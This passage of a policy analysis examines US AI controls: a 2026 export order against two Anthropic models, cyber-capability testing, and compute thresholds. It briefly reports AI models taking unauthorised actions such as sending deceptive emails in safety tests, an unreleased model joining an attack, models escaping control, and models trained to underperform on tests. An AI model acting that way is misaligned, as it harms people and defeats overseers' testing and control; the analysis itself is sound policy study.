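If the threat is criminals getting past Fable's safeguards, their nationality doesn't matter. Had Anthropic been able to check nationality, an American hacker could have kept using Fable, while a British hospital's security team could not have. The rule also shut out some of the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have fixed the safeguards. The rule makes somewhat more sense if officials mainly feared Chinese spies, but Anthropic already barred use from within China, and a spy can borrow an American's account.

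Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop the release for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. This is plausible, because officials had first asked the company to withdraw the models altogether. If so, the nationality rule reflected the law available to officials rather than the attacker they feared.

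The way the government eased the order supports this view. On June 26 Commerce allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, while the public still could not use Fable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because its users were known organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

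Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and fix security problems, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests. None of these measures depends on a user's nationality.

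### Executive Order 14409

The executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defined the danger by what a model can do. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

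Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Much of the rest of the order concerns defence, including a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The new tests cover only cyber abilities, a narrower scope than that of Executive Order 14110. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

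The framework is formally voluntary, but declining to take part became riskier after June because a developer that does so might receive another letter. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

These tests might not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says it worked with the US government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. The two sides had not agreed on a standard for how serious a bypass must be before a company has to withdraw a model. A test of raw ability doesn't provide one, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score with their safeguards off.

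### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended meetings about it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out models that anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

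Critics from several camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only companies have seen can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the rulebook a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports both views, along with smaller developers' worry that customers will prefer government-approved models. She also points out that the framework leaves out downloadable Chinese models, which are among those that worry Washington most.

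A White House official answered that officials don't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is better, because published questions could teach hackers which methods work, and developers could train a model to do badly on them. But this doesn't justify hiding the review procedure or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

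The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do secret work for the government, also assess the models. That would take more time and money but would allow an independent check without publishing the tests. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

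### Testing ability and counting operations

A compute threshold is easy to apply because the developer only has to do a short calculation. A capability test requires skilled staff, secure computers and often a version of the model with weaker safeguards. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments when SecureWorld published *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, so such tests are practical, but they can go wrong. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests in which Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

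Training compute is also known before there is a model to test. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, but by then a company's own staff may have used one for months. A review that starts 30 days before release can come too late for dangers that arise earlier, as when an unreleased model took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

A developer can challenge a compute figure with its own records, but test results are harder to dispute because they depend on the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and officials share their classified assessments only "as appropriate" under the order. Even without secrecy, people can disagree about what a result means, as they did in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to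 turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. A common scale would help, though a developer proposing one has an interest in how others judge its safeguards.

Each method also misses some dangers. A compute threshold excludes small models, but it covers a large one even if nobody has yet discovered what it can do. Testers find only the abilities they look for, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

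Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, either. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 3 per cent of attempts, and testers try it 100 times. The chance that they see no success at all is:

0.97^100 = about 0.05, or 5 per cent

The testers might then conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. But a hacker who let it try 1,000 times could expect about 30 successes.

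### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 officials faced a danger that could arise without a model's public release or a bypass of its safeguards. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

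Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms, and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). An attacker needs knowledge that, for now, perhaps only the two companies and the government have. That knowledge is a weak chokepoint, because two teams made such discoveries independently and a third could do the same. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

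Secrecy therefore mainly gives defenders time to replace the cryptography. The replacements are the US post-quantum standards, which were designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The switch will protect new messages whoever the attacker is, but not those that someone has already intercepted and stored.

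Outsiders can't judge how urgent the threat from these discoveries is until the companies or the government release more details. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and on December 2 three federal bodies, including the NSA, also reported no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both assessments could be right if an attack is still difficult and the information has to stay secret for many years.

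## Which controls work against a threat they were not built for

New cryptography protects messages whoever the attacker is, but most controls on AI are less versatile because officials wrote them around something a particular attacker needed. The table rates nine controls against six threats. "Yes" means the control makes the harm much slower or more expensive to cause, "partly" means it does so only for some attackers or for a limited time, and "no" means it makes little difference. A dagger (†) marks a threat that officials had, or probably had, in mind.

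| Control | Nuclear simulation | Weapons that recognise targets | Surveillance | A rival state's frontier models | Misuse by individuals | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity listings of 2015 and 2019 | Partly†: delay known sites, which can switch suppliers | No: ordinary chips from any seller will do | Partly†: cover even slow chips, but only for listed firms | Partly: developers can use subsidiaries or rent chips | No: officials have no names to list | No: the developer is not a foreign buyer |
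| Detector software control, 2020 | No: covers only image software | No†: free tools do the same job | No: covers terrain, not faces | No: covers no general models | No: a hacker doesn't need it | No: restricts exports, not behaviour |
| Chip limits of 2022 and 2023 | Partly†: count the wrong kind of arithmetic | No†: a detector runs on a slower chip | No†: police in Urumqi used slower chips | Yes†: large training runs take thousands of fast chips | No: a user needs only the finished model | No: American developers can buy freely |
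| Reports on training above 10^26 operations, 2023 | No: a simulation is not a training run | No: a detector takes about 10^18 | No: face recognition is far below the threshold | No: Chinese developers had no duty to report | Partly†: could warn officials but stopped nobody | Partly†: covered self-replication tests, if companies ran them |
| Rules on use (Pentagon directive, EU bans) | No: a nuclear state can ignore them | Partly†: bind only armies that accept them | Partly†: bind police at home, not abroad | No: a rival can ignore them | No: a criminal can ignore them | Partly: testing and human approval also limit a faulty system |
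| US investment rule, 2025 | No: weapons laboratories have state money | Partly†: a developer can hide a military purpose | Partly†: other investors can step in | Partly†: withholds expertise more than money | No: a user needs no investor | No: leaves out American developers |
| State safety plans and incident reports | No: no frontier model is involved | No: a detector is far below the threshold | No: surveillance is not a listed harm | No: a theft counts only if it injures someone | Partly†: reports come after the harm | Partly†: the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted |
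| Federal cyber tests, 2026 | No: measure only hacking | No: measure only hacking | No: measure only hacking | No: Chinese developers don't take part | Partly†: miss biological weapons | Partly: hacking skill helps a model escape, but tests come late |
| Order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | No: covered two language models | No: a drone uses a far smaller model | No: police have other software | Partly†: rivals could still build their own | Yes†: nobody could use the two models | No: the developer still had them |

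Officials had the threat in mind in 19 of the 54 combinations of control and threat, and the control helps at least partly in 16 of those. It helps in only three of the other 35. Some of those 35 pair a control with a threat nobody would expect it to affect, such as a hacking test with warhead design, so the count exaggerates how badly controls work against new threats. In all three exceptions, the new threat depends on a thing, a person or an ability that the control already covered.

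### Conditions for carrying over

A control is likely to carry over if four things are true of the new threat:

- The attacker needs something that passes through the same chokepoint.
- The quantity officials measure still rises and falls with the harm.
- The law can reach someone who is able to prevent the harm.
- Officials can observe the fact on which the rule depends.

A control can work against a threat it was not built for when both threats depend on the same restricted input. The listing of Sugon over military and nuclear simulation also happened to affect police surveillance, because both uses depended on high-end American processors. The same kind of listing would hardly affect a drone that recognises trucks, because the drone doesn't need those processors.

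The controls used the same chokepoint for Nvidia's H800, but chip speed was no longer a good proxy for the threat. The H800 was slow at simulating warheads but fast at training language models, so no single speed limit could rank it correctly for both uses.

The law often cannot control a model once its developer has published it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run it. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. A chip limit that slows a rival's training therefore does very little to stop someone who downloads a published model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

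Many rules on use fail because they depend on facts that officials can't observe. For example, officials can't see whether an operator approves a drone's attacks, or whether a customer uses rented chips for a recommender system or a language model.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA comes close to meeting all four conditions. The sequence is closely tied to the harm, and the supplier can read it before shipping. Some suppliers already screened orders before chatbots existed. However, buyers without federal funding can avoid the screening because the law does not reach them.

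The conditions also apply to the threats a control was built for. The 2020 control on detector software, for example, failed the chokepoint condition even against the weapons BIS probably had in mind.

Loss of control is the hardest threat to address with rules written for other threats, because the developer already has the chips and the weights, so there is no sale to block. Barnett describes how governments could reuse the training threshold to address it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Governments would ban training above the threshold instead of asking for reports, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. For this to work, Barnett says, advanced models must need large, monitored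 clusters (the chokepoint condition) and models below the threshold must stay harmless (the proxy condition). Better training methods weaken both conditions.

Combining controls could cover some of the gaps. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask a model, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all three is harder than evading one, but the limits on questions and the identity checks don't affect someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

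### Gupta and Reddie's case against compute

Gupta and Reddie make the most direct argument that US policy chose the wrong thing to measure. By "LLM mirage" they mean the belief that the computing power used to build a system mostly determines how dangerous it is, so that restricting computing power is enough to prevent misuse. (An LLM is a large language model.) Their argument has four steps:

1. Research on scaling made training compute look like a reliable one-number summary of how advanced a model is.
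2. Officials went further than the research. They moved from "leading models need a lot of computing power" to "computing power indicates the risk of weapons".
3. People can build effective weapons with far less, if they have specialised data and efficient methods.
4. Officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so they had no fixed standard to defend when companies and diplomats objected to a threshold.

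For the third step they cite the small models on Ukrainian drones, the Zhousidun dataset of warships, and strong Chinese language models trained on chips that the export rules allowed. For the fourth they cite the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule and the decision to sell H200s to China.

They propose to define the harm first. Under their definition, an AI system is weaponised if someone deliberately uses it, or if it is immediately able, to do any of the following:

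- cause physical, digital or psychological harm
- create an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, as when a cheap drone destroys an expensive tank
- make such effects materially easier to bring about

This approach follows the law of war, which judges a weapon by its effects and how an army uses it. Computing power plays no part in the definition, so a small targeting model can count as a weapon and a large office assistant might not.

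Government testers would then measure these abilities directly. For instance, they would ask a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, rather than to describe a nerve agent. They would time how long the model takes to write a working attack on flawed software, and check how well it recognises targets when the sensor is damaged. They would specify the data, hardware and conditions for each test, and the Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds based on the results.

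### Testing the argument

The drone evidence counts heavily against the 2023 BIS rule limiting fast chips, but hardly at all against Executive Order 14110. BIS named automatic target recognition as a reason for its limits, and a detector that runs on a slow chip is a direct counterexample. The executive order addressed other dangers. Small weapons models fall outside its 10^26 threshold, but they are not evidence that the threshold failed against the dangers it was stated to address.

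DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that were legal only because of a gap in the 2022 rule, so the Chinese language models are weaker evidence than they look.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports half of the argument. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance for the best models but mattered much less for weaker ones. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed low score fell 50-fold in little more than two years, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

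Computing power therefore predicts well which company or country will have the best model. But most of the harms officials fear depend on whether a particular model has reached a particular ability, which computing power predicts poorly. The link between computing power and actual danger is even weaker, because MMLU-Pro doesn't measure help with weapons.

Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition would not count a crop-monitoring model as a weapon if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets. But someone with suitable pictures can train a small detector from scratch in under an hour on one fast chip, so it is unclear what "substantial" would rule out. The definition also doesn't specify how much help is "material", which is roughly what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June 2026.

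Better measurement can't create a chokepoint either. Suppose the tests show that a board sold for hobby robots is enough for a targeting system. BIS could lower its chip limit to cover such boards, but would then need to license a vast trade in ordinary electronics. Or it could leave them alone, and officials would know about the danger without having a way to control it. Gupta and Reddie's narrower claim still holds despite these objections. They call compute thresholds an "unstable substitute" for defining and testing the danger, but don't claim that compute is irrelevant.

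### A filter or a barrier

Sara Hooker, who headed the research laboratory of the model developer Cohere, made a broader criticism in 2024, calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) explains the reasoning to policymakers. Better data and later adjustments can improve a model without more training compute. The same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Developers may also design their models to stay under a threshold instead of making them safer.

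Cohere contrasts this with medicine, where doctors use a threshold for low birth weight because the link between weight and harm is direct and well documented. It also points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. That example is less striking when measured in compute. Falcon learned from about 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama from about 15 trillion, so the formula for language models gives:

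- Falcon: 6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^12 = about 3.8 × 10^24 operations
- Llama: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = about 7.2 × 10^23 operations

Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold difference is still a problem for anyone who wants to use compute to rank models by danger.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly don't want a threshold alone to trigger heavy duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" because it is only loosely related to a model's prediction error, as the error is to the model's abilities and its abilities are to risk. They argue that such a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, and that the test results should determine any heavier ones. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds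 for AI governance*, likewise treat a threshold as a filter that needs a mechanism for updating. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the two defences are not fully independent.

Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a smaller platform can also do harm. Regulators accept some mistakes because counting users is quicker than assessing every website.

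Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of a model's danger. They disagree about whether a compute threshold is still worth having, which depends on how many dangerous models fall below it and what else officials could use before a model exists. The defenders have the better case for general-purpose models, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. They are themselves unsure about specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler note that these models generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, that there is little research on how they scale, and that a threshold low enough to cover them would bring in a great many developers.

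Updating a threshold is also complicated because it may need to move in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a smaller model can now do what a large one did before. But there is reason to raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips bring small companies within its scope.

### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

The case for lowering thresholds depends on a rate that researchers have trouble measuring. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then:

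compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates *g* at about 1.6 for models of fixed size trained on fixed data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks and arrived at about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, including improvements made after the main training run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure. The last column shows how long each would take to bring an ability from the American threshold of 10^26 operations down to the European one of 10^25:

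| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach leaves out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI follows the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute. That is more relevant to a threshold, because officials have to worry about the most efficient developer, not the average one. But such trends often rest on a handful of models. Ho and colleagues got estimates from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they used for calibration, and Epoch AI's 80 per cent range runs from 2 to 50.

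Small developers may also gain less than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes pay off more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, transformers were about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, someone with a few chips can't benefit fully from the methods of the largest laboratories. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23.

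Meanwhile the largest models keep growing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* both put the growth of their training compute at about fivefold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and take the middle estimate of 6:

- after 5 months, a developer needs less than 10^26 operations to match it
- after 2 years, it takes 2 × 10^26 ÷ 36 = about 5.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too
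- by then the largest models use 25 times as much as before, or 5 × 10^27

A fixed threshold would have covered the model in which the ability first appeared, but missed many of the later models that reproduced it. Such a threshold is much better for detecting a new ability than for stopping its spread. For the same reason, delaying a rival's access to chips can postpone the rival's gaining an ability without preventing it, as the Diffusion Rule's 12-month lead implied.

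### Ability added after training

An alarm of this kind works only if new abilities come from larger training runs, but since late 2024 they have also come from other sources. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, get much of their ability from extra training at the end and from more computing during use. The best models' score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Ho and colleagues also found that the speed of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, although their method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. Most of the period that Mertens and colleagues studied came before this change.

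The extra training adds little to the compute total that officials count. DeepSeek used about 5 per cent as many chip-hours to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that improvements after the main run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They would still count only the main run, because many companies adjust the same model repeatedly and can't reasonably report every version.

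Computing during use doesn't enter the total at all. Take a model that writes a working attack on a program in 10 per cent of attempts. A hacker who lets it try 20 times and checks each result has this chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9^20 = about 0.88, or 88 per cent

A law based only on training compute treats a model the same however it is used. Ansari finds that none of the compute thresholds in the EU, US and UK imposes any duty on how a model is used, but still considers them useful for deciding which models to examine first.

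This shift weakens chip controls less than it weakens training thresholds, because long reasoning for many users takes a lot of hardware. Barnett suggests that if dangerous uses need that much hardware, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments can monitor. That might be true of a state running thousands of copies of a model, but not of the hacker with 20 attempts.

### Other explanations for the choice of control

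Officials nearly always named a threat, but that doesn't prove the threat determined which controls they chose. They may have chosen controls that relied on things they could count, that the law already allowed, or that companies would accept. Most of the cases fit several of these explanations. A case helps tell them apart when officials chose a control other than the one that suited the threat.

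Convenience has some influence on the choice of controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies, which helps account for the popularity of thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending. The clearest example is the chip limit of 4,800, which BIS kept when its main concern changed to large models. If the threat had determined the number, BIS should at least have recalculated it when the threat changed.

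But officials have also given up easy measures when the threat required it. In 2015 BIS already had a limit on computer speed, which it had just loosened, yet it restricted the Chinese supercomputing centres by name. The 2021 spyware rule replaced most of a product test with questions about the buyer and the purpose, which are much harder to check. The stated threats can explain both choices, and convenience can't, because the danger lay in who owned the machine or used the tool.

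Available legal powers best explain the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The order restricted users by nationality because export law works that way, although the feared hackers could have any nationality. A law on defence production had a similar but smaller effect in 2024, when it led BIS to justify its questions about dangerous models mainly by the needs of the defence industry. A shortage of legal power can't explain why California chose published plans and incident reports in SB 53, because its legislature could have written a licence, a ban or a liability rule instead.

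The governor's veto of the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier and the sale of H200s both fit better with an explanation based on industry's interests. In 2026 BIS still described Chinese military use as a danger, but it made it possible to sell China chips that are much faster than the H20, which it had temporarily blocked in 2025. Gupta and Reddie take the decision as proof that security had become a label for whatever threshold was convenient. Chatham House is more even-handed, writing that both the Biden and Trump administrations saw advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with.

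"Industry" is a vague explanation, though, because companies want different things. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, Anthropic wanted strict controls, and OpenAI asked California for a tougher law. Officials also imposed heavy burdens on companies when they chose to, as they did on Nvidia with the H20 and on Anthropic with its newest models. Commercial pressure seems to explain when officials relaxed a control better than it explains which kind of control they chose.

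Even the H200 decision may have followed from a change in how officials saw the threat. They may have come to believe that a China with its own chip industry was a greater long-term danger than one that buys American chips. The government gave both commercial and security reasons, which doesn't settle which came first.
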